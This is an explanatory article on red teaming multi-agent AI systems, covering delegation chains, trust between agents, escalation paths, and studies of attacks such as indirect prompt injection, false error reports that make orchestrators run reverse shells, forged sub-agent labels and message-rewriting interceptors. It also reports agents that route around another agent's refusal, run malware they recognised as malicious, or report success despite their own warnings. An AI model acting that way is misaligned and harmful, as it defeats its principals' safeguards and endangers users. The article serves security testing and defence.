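# Red teaming multi-agent AI systems: testing delegation, trust between agents and escalation paths

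## What is tested when agents delegate to other agents

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails. Red teamers testing a single language model mostly try to make it produce something it should refuse. When several models work together, and some of them can send email, run programs or move money, red teamers can also attack the messages between the models and the permissions each model holds.

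An agent, in this field, is a language model that can act through tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a repeating loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, and the model receives the result. A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. The link may be a written message, a call from one program to another, or a folder that both agents can write to. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in insurance, finance and online retail, and found that few of them connected agents by design in mid-2026. Coding assistants were the main exception, since some start worker agents and give each one part of the job.

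An orchestrator is an agent that splits up a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called sub-agents, and combines their results. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that an orchestrator often chooses its next step based on the status reports and error messages that sub-agents send back, so those reports affect what the system does as much as the actual content does.

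A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also applies the term to orchestrators, sub-agents and even tools, but the narrower definition distinguishes the people who grant authority from the software that receives it. A delegation chain is the sequence of agents through which a task passes from the principal to the agent that finally acts. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes the chain as rooted "ideally, in a human grant", and much red teaming examines what happens when it is not.

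### A payment that nobody ordered

In an invented example, a company uses three agents to handle its supplier invoices. The mail reader can open the invoice inbox and send summaries to the coordinator. The coordinator keeps the list of open invoices and assigns tasks to the other two agents. The payer is the only agent that can transfer money from the company's account, up to €5,000 at a time, and it must ask the finance manager about anything larger. On Monday, a purchasing clerk who has the right to order payments to suppliers tells the coordinator to deal with this week's invoices.

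A stranger posing as a known supplier then emails the inbox. The stranger asks for €4,800, gives a new bank account, and claims that the finance manager has already agreed to the payment and the new account.

This is a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads as material for its task but that contains an attacker's instructions. This variety is usually called indirect injection, as in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026), because the text arrives in a document or a tool's output. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text in as a user. A false statement in the email about who approved what is enough, so the attack resembles ordinary invoice fraud and nothing in the email needs to look like a hacking attempt.

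| What happens | Permission in use | Check that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The mail reader summarises the email for the coordinator, including the claim that the finance manager agreed | Reading the inbox, writing to the coordinator | Label each statement with its source, so that the claim arrives as the sender's claim |
| The coordinator lists the invoice as approved | Keeping the invoice list | Accept invoices only on a form with fixed fields and none for approval; look approvals up in the finance manager's own records |
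| The coordinator assigns the payment to the payer | Assigning tasks | Compare the amount with a purchase order and the bank account with the supplier's file |
| The payer accepts the task | Taking tasks from the coordinator | Establish again, for this one payment, which person authorised it |
| The payer sends €4,800 | Paying up to €5,000 | Make the bank interface refuse unknown accounts whatever the model outputs, or send every new account to the finance manager |

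Every entry in the middle column is something the agent may do. The stranger gets the money anyway.

The checks differ a good deal in strength. Reid and colleagues favour the fixed form, which they call a structured handoff, and fresh authorisation at each privileged action. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for VotalAI, a company that sells agent-security software, would rely only on checks that run outside the language model, because an attacker who can steer the model can also steer its judgement about permissions. That seems right, but software outside the model can enforce only the rules that somebody wrote down, and an instruction such as "deal with this week's invoices" names no payees, amounts or closing date. Surapani and colleagues see this gap between a goal in plain language and a limit that a machine can check in most delegation to agents.

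### The confused deputy

The pattern is older than language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

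Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the system and whoever was running it, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Blocking the billing file by name would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, so that users can hand over only the access they have. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it by someone who lacks that authority. The payer is in the same position as the compiler, because it holds the company's authority over a bank account and receives a request whose real author has none.

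*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy using the set $R$ of permitted pairs of actor and resource. An agent $a$ is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource $s$ for a user $u$, where $(a,s) \in R$ but $(u,s) \notin R$. In the paper's example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent with administrator rights for everyone's salary.

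Here $u$ is the authenticated user who started the task. In the purchasing system that is the clerk, who may order payments, so the condition, read strictly, does not hold, and the term does not cover the theft of the €4,800. Surapani and colleagues, like Dantuluri and Sundi, use the term more widely, for any attack in which hostile content makes an agent use its legitimate authority for the attacker's purpose. The wider use suits multi-agent systems better, because the problem arises when the person who starts a task did not write the request that reaches the last agent, which is often the case in these systems.

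### Chain, trust and path

A red team could test three different things in the purchasing system, and they call for different experiments.

To test the delegation chain, the tester checks whether limits on the clerk's authority are passed on. If the clerk may order payments only to suppliers, the payer might receive that limit, or just an amount and an account number. Surapani and colleagues describe how each handoff can compress, alter or drop the context, until the final call carries valid credentials but no trace of what the person wanted. A tester can look for this without playing an attacker, by adding a restriction at the top of the chain and checking whether it is still there at the bottom.

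Inter-agent trust is an agent's readiness to act on a message because it comes from another agent. Testers can measure it by sending the same message from different agents. Suppose the payer receives the same request for €4,800 from the coordinator, from the mail reader and from an agent it has never dealt with. If it pays only the coordinator, it is relying on the coordinator's name, and an attacker will want to impersonate the coordinator. If it pays all three, the problem is not trust between agents, because the payer pays whoever asks. Some trust is still necessary, since a payer that queried every task would be no use to the company.

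An escalation path is a sequence of calls between agents that carries a request to an agent with greater permissions than the requester has. The result is privilege escalation, meaning actions or data that the requester's own permissions do not allow. In the example, the path runs from the inbox through the mail reader and the coordinator to the payer. Triedman and colleagues represent a multi-agent system as a directed graph, with agents as points and connections as arrows. To find possible paths on such a graph, the tester starts wherever an outsider can get text in and looks for routes to an agent with real power. An attacker can use a route only if each agent along it passes the request on, so testing a route also involves testing the trust between agents.

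"Escalation" also has an office meaning, used in banks and call centres, of referring a case to someone more senior. The payer's duty to ask the finance manager about sums above €5,000 is escalation in this sense, but "human approval step" is a clearer name. A company wants its approval steps to work and its escalation paths to be closed, so the results of a test that confuses the two will be hard to interpret. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* treats inter-agent trust escalation and the bypass of human approval as separate failures. To test an approval step, the tester checks whether the agent refers the decision when it must, and whether the person then sees enough to refuse. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, imagine a screen that shows the first agent's general intention but hides the fact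 that a second agent will call a payment service. They compiled their list of threats with the help of generative AI and did not test this one, but a busy manager could plausibly approve such a request.

### Where the attacker stands

Studies of multi-agent systems place the attacker in very different positions.

An ordinary user has an account and the right to give the system tasks. The salary request is an attack by such a user. In the purchasing system, this user might be a junior employee who is allowed to file invoices but not order payments, and who asks the coordinator to pay a friend's firm. Surapani and colleagues include careless users as well as malicious ones, since the system should refuse such requests from either.

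Some attackers can only write content that the system reads. They have no account and cannot give the system a task. Triedman and colleagues assume an attacker in this position, who controls only a file or web page that one of the agents will open. They also assume that every agent is benign. The user is the victim. The stranger with the false invoice is in this position, as is anyone else who knows the company's email address.

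An attacker can control an agent that already belongs to the system, either by hijacking it or by building it as a hostile supplier. An attacker who controls the mail-reading agent doesn't need to send an email, because that agent can report invoices that never arrived. Dantuluri and Sundi assume the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the agent's every output, and require that even this agent should be unable to exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it.

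Other attackers alter the messages between agents rather than the agents themselves. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can read and rewrite the messages that reach one victim agent. The attacker knows what task the system is doing but not which models it runs on or how the agents connect, and cannot tamper with the other agents, their links or their tools. In the purchasing system, this attacker would change the account number in the coordinator's message to the payer. This kind of access is most plausible where agents run on different servers and communicate over a network. If the agents all run inside one company's own program, someone who could rewrite their messages would probably have broken into that program already.

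Finally, an attacker may control several agents and have them vouch for one another. Reid and colleagues call this a Sybil attack, the established security term for one party posing as many independent ones. Suppose the company opens its system to suppliers' agents, and the coordinator accepts a change of bank account once two other agents confirm it. An attacker who registers three agents can use one to request the change and the other two to confirm it.

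### What a success rate measures

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. He et al., for example, count a success when the system's output shows the behaviour they specified beforehand, and average over the whole dataset. The choice of goal and denominator can change the rate a lot. Suppose a red team tries ten emails on each of 20 invoice runs, for 200 attempts in all. The coordinator lists the false invoice in 140 attempts. The payer pays it in 30 attempts, spread across 12 of the 20 runs. The success rate is then 70% (false invoices listed, per attempt), 15% (payments, per attempt) or 60% (runs with at least one payment). All three are correct, but a reader given only the percentage cannot tell which one it is.

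Even when two tests use the same goal and denominator, their success rates are not comparable if the attackers start from different positions. If a stranger's emails produce a payment 15% of the time, the company has a serious problem, because emails are free and the stranger can keep sending them. If an attacker who already controls the coordinator gets a payment only 15% of the time, the payer's defences are rather good. An attacker who controls the payer itself will succeed every time, so testing that case teaches nothing. A 90% rate for rewritten messages in one system and a 15% rate for hostile emails in another therefore do not show which system is safer.

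The attacker's position also determines which defence is worth using. Cryptographic signatures on the messages between agents would expose the swapped account number. They would not catch the false claim in the email, because the mail reader would put a valid signature on the summary that repeats it.

### Why testing each agent alone can miss the failure

Each of the three agents in the purchasing system could pass a sensible test on its own. The mail reader summarises accurately, so its summary of the stranger's email includes the claim that the finance manager gave approval. The coordinator turns listed invoices into tasks. The payer turns away outsiders and refuses to send €6,000 without asking. The system fails because each agent acts as if someone earlier in the chain had checked the claim, and tests of single agents don't cover that assumption.

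Reid and colleagues therefore want testers to assemble all the agents as the organisation will run them, in a closed environment, and let them interact over many rounds, because some failures take time to build up. This is more work, and when the assembled system fails, it may not be obvious which agent to repair. Tests of single agents still have some value. A tester who posed as the coordinator and sent the payer a well-formed but false task would catch part of the problem. But the tester would have to think of that message first, whereas in the assembled system the mail reader and the coordinator produced it together in the course of their normal work.

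## Experiments on requests passed from one agent to another

The payer in the purchasing example might refuse a stranger's request for €4,800, then make the same payment when the coordinator asks for it. Trust in the coordinator is only one possible explanation, because several other things usually change when a request passes through another agent. The coordinator has reworded a suspicious email as an ordinary task, and the payer no longer sees the email. The agent that did see it may run on a cheaper, less careful model than the payer's.

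A fair test of whether the sender of a request matters changes only the sender and keeps the wording, the tools and the receiving model the same. Few experiments do this, which is one reason researchers disagree about what causes agents to comply with unsafe requests from other agents. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats agents' default trust in one another as a security problem in itself. Other researchers blame weak models in the chain. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on this question.

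### A false error report

In the attack that Triedman and colleagues tested in March 2025, a user asks the system to open a file or a web page. A sub-agent opens it and returns the contents, which the attacker has written to look like an error report. In this fake report, the attacker claims that the file must be run as a program before it can be displayed. The orchestrator's job includes working around errors, so it instructs the agent that runs code to run the file.

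The sub-agent worked correctly here, since it passed on what it read. But the orchestrator cannot distinguish a report about the file from text that came from the file. Triedman and colleagues call this laundering because the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as the output of a trusted agent.

The experimenters tried the attack on three open-source toolkits for building multi-agent systems, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They tested three of AutoGen's methods for choosing which agent acts next, making five set-ups in all. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though the Gemini models did not work with Crew AI. In most runs the hidden program was a reverse shell, which makes the user's computer connect to the attacker's and accept commands from it. The experimenters altered the code-running agent so that it left a marker and stopped when it was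 about to run the program. They ran each combination of set-up and model 60 times per type of carrier, using three versions of the false error and two phrasings of the user's request, with ten repetitions of each pairing.

When a web page carried the attack, the reported success rate per run, averaged over models, ranged from 45% for MetaGPT to 64% for one AutoGen set-up. However, AutoGen's three averages for the web page exactly match the means of the model-by-model figures for a local file, and vice versa, so two columns seem to have been swapped. If the model-by-model figures are labelled correctly, the top of the range is 77%. Either way, the results vary widely between models. GPT-4o-mini ran the program every time in one AutoGen set-up, while Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 2% of runs in MetaGPT.

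The models date from 2024, so the rates do not show how often the same page would hijack a current system. Four months later, the security firm Trail of Bits released working demonstrations of this kind of hijacking with *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), so the mechanism at least did not depend on one laboratory's set-up.

Triedman and colleagues also directly asked the same systems to carry out the malicious action. GPT-4o refused 72% of these requests and never ran the program, whereas in the web-page attack it ran the program in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the set-up. GPT-4o-mini behaved similarly. The Gemini models never refused a direct request and completed about 40% of them, so for these models the comparison provides little evidence about delegation. Three older prompt-injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of trials.

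The striking GPT-4o result does not isolate the effect of the sender, because the direct request named a harmful action while the web page disguised that action as a way of reading a file. A person who typed the disguised version might have fooled GPT-4o just as often, but the experiment did not test this.

The attack worked about as well in AutoGen's round-robin set-up as elsewhere. The agents there take turns in a fixed order, so there is no orchestrator whose choice of the next agent the attacker could redirect. Each agent could see part of what the others had done, which was apparently enough for the attack to work.

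### When an agent saw the danger

In some of these runs, an agent recognised that the program was dangerous, but the system ran it anyway. In one Crew AI run, the system reasoned that running the file could be a security risk and decided to read it safely instead. It made a harmless dummy file, read that, and noticed that the user had not wanted this. It then ran the real file.

In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write anything malicious. The file-browsing agent then wrote a reverse shell itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-execution agent ran it. In several other Crew AI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to go ahead.

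In another run, the user asked only for a description of a harmless file. The system described it, then explored the folder, found one of the experimenters' attack files and ran it.

Triedman and colleagues don't report how many such runs there were, but these runs matter for how a red team scores its tests. In these systems, one agent's refusal is just a message that doesn't bind the others. An orchestrator built to work around failed steps may treat a refusal as one and look for another way to finish the task. A tester who marks a run as safe once one agent has refused will therefore sometimes be wrong, and should check what the rest of the system did next.

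### One command from a person, a document and a peer

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) compared senders directly in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They gave 18 models a tool for running commands and tried three ways of making each one install malware. In the first, a user typed the instructions. In the second, the agent retrieved a document containing the instructions in invisible white text while answering an innocent question. In the third, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, the only one that could run commands.

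Seventeen of the 18 models (94.4%) installed the malware when the request came from a user, 15 (83.3%) when it came from a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, and that safety training covers interactions with people but not with other AI systems.

The way vulnerable models were counted weakens the first part of that claim. A model counted as vulnerable if the attack worked at least once, and each was tested up to 18 times per sender, with six prompts run up to three times each. The appendix is more informative because it gives results for each combination of model and prompt. Direct instructions worked for 80 of the 108 combinations (74%), poisoned documents for 63 (58%), and requests from another agent for 88 (81%). Requests from another agent were much more effective than documents,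 but only slightly more effective than instructions from a person.

The results also varied by model. Seven models gave in to as many prompts from another agent as from a person, five gave in to fewer, and six gave in to more. Most of the average gap comes from a few models that had resisted people rather well. Claude 4 Opus gave in to two of the six prompts when they came from a person and five when they came from another agent. Claude 4 Sonnet went from one to four, and Llama 4 from none to four.

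Trust between agents may not explain this result. Lupinacci and colleagues say that their design leaves mutual trust as the only relevant factor, but the message also changed. The user's prompt and the poisoned document surrounded the command with demands to act at once, ask no questions and disregard prior knowledge. Some of the text replaced letters with digits, as spam does. A cautious model has good reason to refuse such a message. The first agent removed all this and sent the second agent only the command.

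The standing instructions also differed. The second agent was told that other agents would call on it "to complete specific operations". An agent with that job and a tool for running commands may run a bare command from anyone. The experiment did not test whether the same agent would run the same bare command if a person sent it. If it would, the experiment measured the agent's willingness to use its tool rather than its trust in other agents.

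One follow-up test points towards willingness. The experimenters gave three of the models a tool that could only check whether a computer was reachable on the network. When a user or a document put the malicious command after the network address, all three models passed both to the tool. When the request came from another agent, all three picked out the address and ignored the rest. This is hard to reconcile with a special deference to other agents. The attack through an agent worked again when the tool had an option for running other programs. Lupinacci and colleagues describe the underlying flaw as "capability implies permission", which fits their results better than trust does. Five models ran the malware for a user after recognising it as malicious.

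### A weaker model between the orchestrator and the evidence

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) studied unmodified versions of Claude Code and Codex, the coding assistants of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both products let a strong model delegate work to cheaper sub-agents. In Claude Code, Opus 5 delegated to Haiku 4.5, and in Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to GPT-5.6 Terra.

The task was to answer one of 180 questions about fictional events, such as who designed a certain treaty, from a folder of records. The experimenters left the genuine record in the folder and added forged ones that supported the wrong answer. A careful reader could spot every forgery because it was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked the catalogue line that every genuine record had. The harm in this experiment was a wrong answer rather than a dangerous action, so the results transfer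 to payments or malware only by analogy.

The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 180.

| Product and forgery | Strong model reads alone | Weak model reads alone | Strong delegates to weak | Strong delegates to equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, note by a senior archivist | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | not run | 128 | not run |
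| Codex, note by a senior archivist | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, five forged documents | 99 | not run | 122 | not run |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | not run | 180 | not run |
| Codex, several sources repeating the claim | 0 | not run | 0 | not run |

The last column shows that the strong model does no worse when it delegates to its equal, so delegation alone does not cause the damage. A second control supports this, since delegation over a folder without forgeries produced no wrong answers in either product. In the experimenters' own small test program, three strong models made no errors in 540 runs when reading alone. Delegation to equals led to 11 errors in 540 runs, and delegation to weaker models led to 553 in 900.

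The wording of the task also differed. The strong model reading alone had to choose between two named candidates, while a sub-agent was usually asked to summarise the records. Wang and Mannby describe a control that gives the sub-agent the original question word for word, but they could run it only in their own program and they report no figure for it. The wording may therefore still be part of the cause.

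The main claim, that strong models reading alone make almost no errors in over 1,000 trials, holds only for selected rows. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the correction notice in 172 of 180 trials with no sub-agent involved. Wang and Mannby acknowledge this and say the effect occurs only when the strong reader catches a forgery and the weak one does not. They also designed the forgeries to meet that condition, and they forced the orchestrators to delegate by giving Claude Code's no file tools and instructing Codex's to use a sub-agent. In everyday use, an orchestrator could open the file itself.

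A system's risk depends roughly on its weakest agent, but the system can be safer than that agent and doesn't simply repeat its errors. With five forged documents, the Claude Code system got 75 answers wrong and Haiku alone got 136 wrong, so the orchestrator caught some of the errors. With the archivist's note, the system got 20 wrong and Haiku got 22 wrong, but only five of those questions were the same. The system also missed 15 questions that Haiku alone had answered correctly. Repeated runs of the same question disagreed 13% of the time, which explains some of the difference.

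Claude Code keeps the sub-agents' reports, so Wang and Mannby could check what the reports left out. With the five documents, Opus 5 reading alone remarked on the missing catalogue line in all 180 runs, while Haiku's report mentioned it in only 96. The orchestrator gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 runs where the report omitted the missing line and in 21 of the 96 where the report mentioned it, so some of the errors came from the orchestrator itself. It also did less work after delegating, averaging 3.2 rounds of tool use instead of 6.3. Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation removes the occasion to check, but they say they have not tested this. With the archivist's note, the loss of the warning sign from the report did not predict errors.

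A related test simulated a chain of three agents. An attacker misled a worker, which then reported to a strong model that never saw the source. The strong model repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. It had no other information, so this result is less alarming than it looks. When the strong model could see the source record, it made no errors.

### The label on a sub-agent

An orchestrator must also choose which sub-agent to use, and it often sees little more than a name. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when that name is false. Its benchmark, TrustFork, contains 1,890 tasks built from 30 scenarios, such as an installed cleaning tool that deletes too much. The orchestrator cannot touch the files itself and must work through four sub-agents. One of them has a private goal that makes its advice risky, while the other three side with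 the user. The list of sub-agents can show each one's model, its price tier or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family, and the experimenters can falsify any of these labels. They tested eight orchestrating models in up to three agent programs, OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi, and obtained 27,826 valid runs.

False family labels had the largest effect. The orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks with true labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. The difference was smaller further along the chain, where the risky response determined what the system did in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. The models themselves could account for part of these differences, because in the paired examples that Mao and colleagues print, the set of models behind the labels changes along with the labels.

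The benchmark's most quoted figure is that orchestrators still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases in which another sub-agent had contradicted it. This is an average over 16 systems, whose rates ranged from 48.0% to 100%. These cases are uncommon, since the benchmark recorded 760 runs in which the risky sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction. A language model scored the runs and agreed with human experts on this point in 92.7% of a sample of 96.

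When the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents and one recommended something dangerous, a safer recommendation was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from a sub-agent of the same family as the risky one, compared with 3.3% after a correction from another family.

### Defences and what they cost

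The cheapest defence in these studies is a one-sentence warning. When Wang and Mannby told Claude Code's orchestrator that the folder might be unreliable, wrong answers fell from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced them to 3 in 40, and the sample is too small to distinguish that from the warning's result. An orchestrator told to read the record itself made no errors in 40 runs, but the user then pays for the strong model to do the reading that was meant for the cheaper one. Wang and Mannby did not rewrite their forgeries to get past the warning, so it may work less well against an attacker who knows about it.

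Mao and colleagues tried three measures with one orchestrating model, Minimax-M3: hiding the labels, attaching proof that the labels were genuine, or requiring a check before any change to the files. The harm score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and measures harm in the final state of the task.

| Agent program and measure | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels proved genuine | Check before acting |
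|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, harm score | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenCode, seconds per task | 153 | 270 | 266 | 341 |
| OpenClaw, harm score | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| OpenClaw, seconds per task | 285 | 287 | 269 | 370 |
| Pi, harm score | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |
| Pi, seconds per task | 132 | 160 | 139 | 187 |

Mao and colleagues recommend hiding the labels because doing so improved 20 of the 24 scores they tracked, including the orchestrator's awareness of risk. However, hiding the labels reduced final harm in one program and slightly increased it in the other two. None of the three measures reduced harm consistently. Proof of identity increased harm in all three programs, though only barely in OpenClaw, presumably because a proven label seems like a better reason to trust its owner's recommendations.

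The forced check often had nothing to compare the risky advice against, because a safer response reached the orchestrator in only 20.0% of tasks in OpenClaw. Timing also mattered. Where all four sub-agents had answered and contrary evidence had arrived, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards.

In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) attacked defences against hijacking, where an attacker redirects the orchestrator, as in the false error report. Defences such as LlamaFirewall use another language model to read the traffic between agents and judge whether each step serves the user's original goal. The researchers got past these checks even when an advanced model did the judging. If the user asks to read a file, running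 it can look like a step towards that goal, so the checker may approve it. The checker also sees only part of what is going on.

Their replacement, ControlValve, adapts a method used to protect ordinary programs. It draws up a graph of which agents may call which others, adds rules for each call, and blocks anything outside them. For a request to read a file, the graph can leave out the code-running agent, so no error message can cause that agent to be called. This makes the system less flexible. People use an orchestrator because it can change its plan when something unexpected happens, and a fixed graph blocks some of those changes along with the attacks. An attack that stays within the permitted calls, like the false invoice passed from the mail reader to the payer, is stopped only if it breaks one of the added rules.

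Other defences flag suspicious agents rather than individual steps. They turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cut off agents whose messages have unusual embeddings. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* shows that a stronger attacker can write messages whose embeddings are close to those of harmless messages. Laundered requests would be hard for such a filter to catch even if the attacker didn't do this, because honest agents send them.

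Limits on tools held up best in that they could block an attack without any judgement about who had sent it. In the experiments by Lupinacci and colleagues, the network-checking tool blocked the attack when it came through another agent. It did not block the same attack from a user or a document, because it accepted a second command after the address. A tool that accepted only an address would have blocked all three.

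### Trust or weakness

The cleanest test of whether the sender matters is a side experiment by Wang and Mannby. They delivered the same false report, character for character, either as a sub-agent's result or as a message labelled as coming from a fellow agent. Models adopted it in 102 of 120 cases (85%) as a sub-agent's result and in 18 of 39 (46%) as a fellow agent's message. Models seem to accept what their own tools return, and a sub-agent's report reaches them as a tool result.

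Newer models may be quite hard to persuade with another agent's word alone. Wang and Mannby exposed 18 models to a forged document and, separately, to another agent's bare assertion. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol always accepted the document and never accepted the assertion. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted the document in 25% of cases and the assertion in 58%. Across the 18 models, those that resisted one tended to accept the other (rank correlation −0.76). The experiment tested questions of fact, not commands to install malware, so it does not refute Lupinacci and colleagues. But findings about trust between agents in models from mid-2025 may not hold for later ones.

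A stronger orchestrator can make a system more vulnerable. Triedman and colleagues ran some of their Crew AI attacks with different combinations of models. With GPT-4o as the orchestrator, the attack using a malicious local file succeeded in 68% of runs when the sub-agents also used GPT-4o and in 70% when they used the weaker GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o-mini as the orchestrator, the rates fell to 30% and 48%, respectively. Triedman and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their data-theft runs and suggest, plausibly, that better orchestrators carry out multi-step attacks more reliably. If so, a weaker model can accidentally protect a system from attacks that take skill to carry out.

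The two explanations fit different failures. When the attack is a false statement, it succeeds mainly because the deciding agent works from a summary, and a weak sub-agent omits the details that would have revealed the forgery. Using a stronger sub-agent or giving the deciding agent access to the original fixes much of this. When the attack is a command, an agent runs it because it has the tool and the request looks like routine work. Passing the request through another agent helps the attacker mostly by making it look routine. Limiting what the tool can do helps against these attacks, but a stronger model may not.

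Neither case requires an agent to have any particular loyalty to other agents, though labels and channels clearly affect how likely it is to comply. None of these studies has compared how one agent, with the same tools and standing instructions, responds to the same bare command from a person, a document and another agent. Until someone does that with current models, there isn't enough evidence to claim that agents obey each other where they would refuse a person.

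## Experiments on altered messages and compromised agents

The attackers in the delegation experiments could only plant text or forge a label that an agent might act on. Other researchers place the attacker inside the system, either between two agents or in control of one. High success rates are less surprising with this access, so the more useful results are about which arrangements of agents contain the damage.

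### Rewriting one agent's messages

He et al. placed a language model between one victim agent and all the agents that write to it. At each exchange $t$, this interceptor $A$ receives the messages meant for the victim, $M^t$, its own previous instruction to the victim, $I^{t-1}$, and the attacker's goal, $G$. It assesses how far the previous instruction advanced the goal, then writes a new one, $I^t = A(I^{t-1}, M^t, G)$, that fits the victim's role. It can assess its progress only from what the other agents write to the victim next.

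In some tests, the goal was to make the system refuse every request. In others, the goal was to make it answer multiple-choice questions with the letter four places after the right one, such as F instead of B. For programming tasks, the goal was to make it add a function that scans the names of the user's files. All the agents ran on GPT-4o.

The researchers connected the agents in four ways. In the chain, three agents each wrote only to the next, and the last one answered. In the complete graph, three agents all wrote to one another, and a separate model read the discussion and gave the answer. In the tree, two pairs of agents reported to two parents, who decided the answer together. The fourth arrangement connected four agents at random. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the attack succeeded in AutoGen.

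| Goal and task | Chain | Tree | Complete graph | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, biology | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Changed answer, physics | 87.6 | 45.4 | 50.9 | 40.8 |
| Added function, HumanEval tasks | 95.2 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 82.6 |
| Added function, MBPP tasks | 96.9 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 76.8 |
| Refusal, biology | 96.3 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 89.2 |
| Refusal, physics | 90.1 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 70.8 |
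| Refusal, HumanEval tasks | 86.5 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 84.9 |
| Refusal, MBPP tasks | 85.9 | 74.1 | 87.8 | 65.8 |

He and colleagues also tested a second toolkit, Camel, but its biology figures for the tree and the complete graph are swapped in one of the paper's tables relative to another.

They conclude that the chain is the most vulnerable structure. In AutoGen, the chain is much worse than the complete graph only for changed answers. In the other rows, the two are within a few points of each other, and the complete graph is sometimes worse. An extra function leaves the program working, so the other agents have little reason to object to it. An answer of F to a question with four options is conspicuous, and agents that can reply may notice it.

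### Why a chain is more exposed

In the chain, only the first agent receives the user's question. The third agent receives only the second agent's message, so it has nothing to check that message against. In the complete graph, the first and third agents still exchange honest messages, and the model that gives the answer reads the whole discussion.

The attack's success depended on the victim's position as well as the structure. In the complete graph, the interceptor normally attacked the agent that spoke second. When it attacked the third and last speaker instead, its success rate at changing biology answers rose from 43.9% to 95.3%, slightly above the rate in the chain. In the tree, attacking a parent instead of a child raised the rate from 40.7% to 67.4%. Open discussion seems to protect a system mainly when honest agents speak after the compromised one. The interceptor's tone also mattered.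 The rates above come from the most persuasive of three prompts, and the mildest changed only 13.6% of biology answers in the complete graph, compared with 43.9% for the most persuasive.

He and colleagues then attacked two ready-made systems that imitate software companies. MetaGPT passes work down a line from product manager to engineer, and the attack succeeded in 76% to 100% of tasks, depending on the victim agent and the task set. In ChatDev, the attack never succeeded through the chief executive or the chief product officer, but it succeeded in 45% to 56% of tasks through the chief technology officer and in 60% to 69% through the programmer. One explanation He and colleagues give is that ChatDev specifies the goal and output of each phase, which leaves less room for a stray instruction. This is a better explanation than the first two agents' lack of a direct part in the coding, because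 MetaGPT's product manager has no direct part in it either, and the attack succeeded through that agent in at least 90% of tasks.

### Signed messages and shared programs

The interceptor's access is plausible mainly for agents that communicate over a network, and He and colleagues did not test how an attacker would gain access to that network. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish attackers who control a participating agent from attackers who control shared parts such as the router or the message store. Rewriting messages inside a single program requires control of those shared parts, and an attacker with that control could often use the tools directly, without persuading any agent.

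Signatures would expose the interceptor's changes unless it held a sender's key, which in practice means controlling the sender. In the chain, the second agent receives messages only from the first, so rewriting those messages is equivalent to controlling the first agent. The 93.1% is therefore a fair estimate of what a compromised first agent could achieve. In the complete graph, the interceptor rewrites both other agents' messages to the victim but not their messages to each other. No single compromised agent could do that, although it could send false messages to every other agent at once, so the 43.9% is neither an upper nor a lower limit for a system with signed messages.

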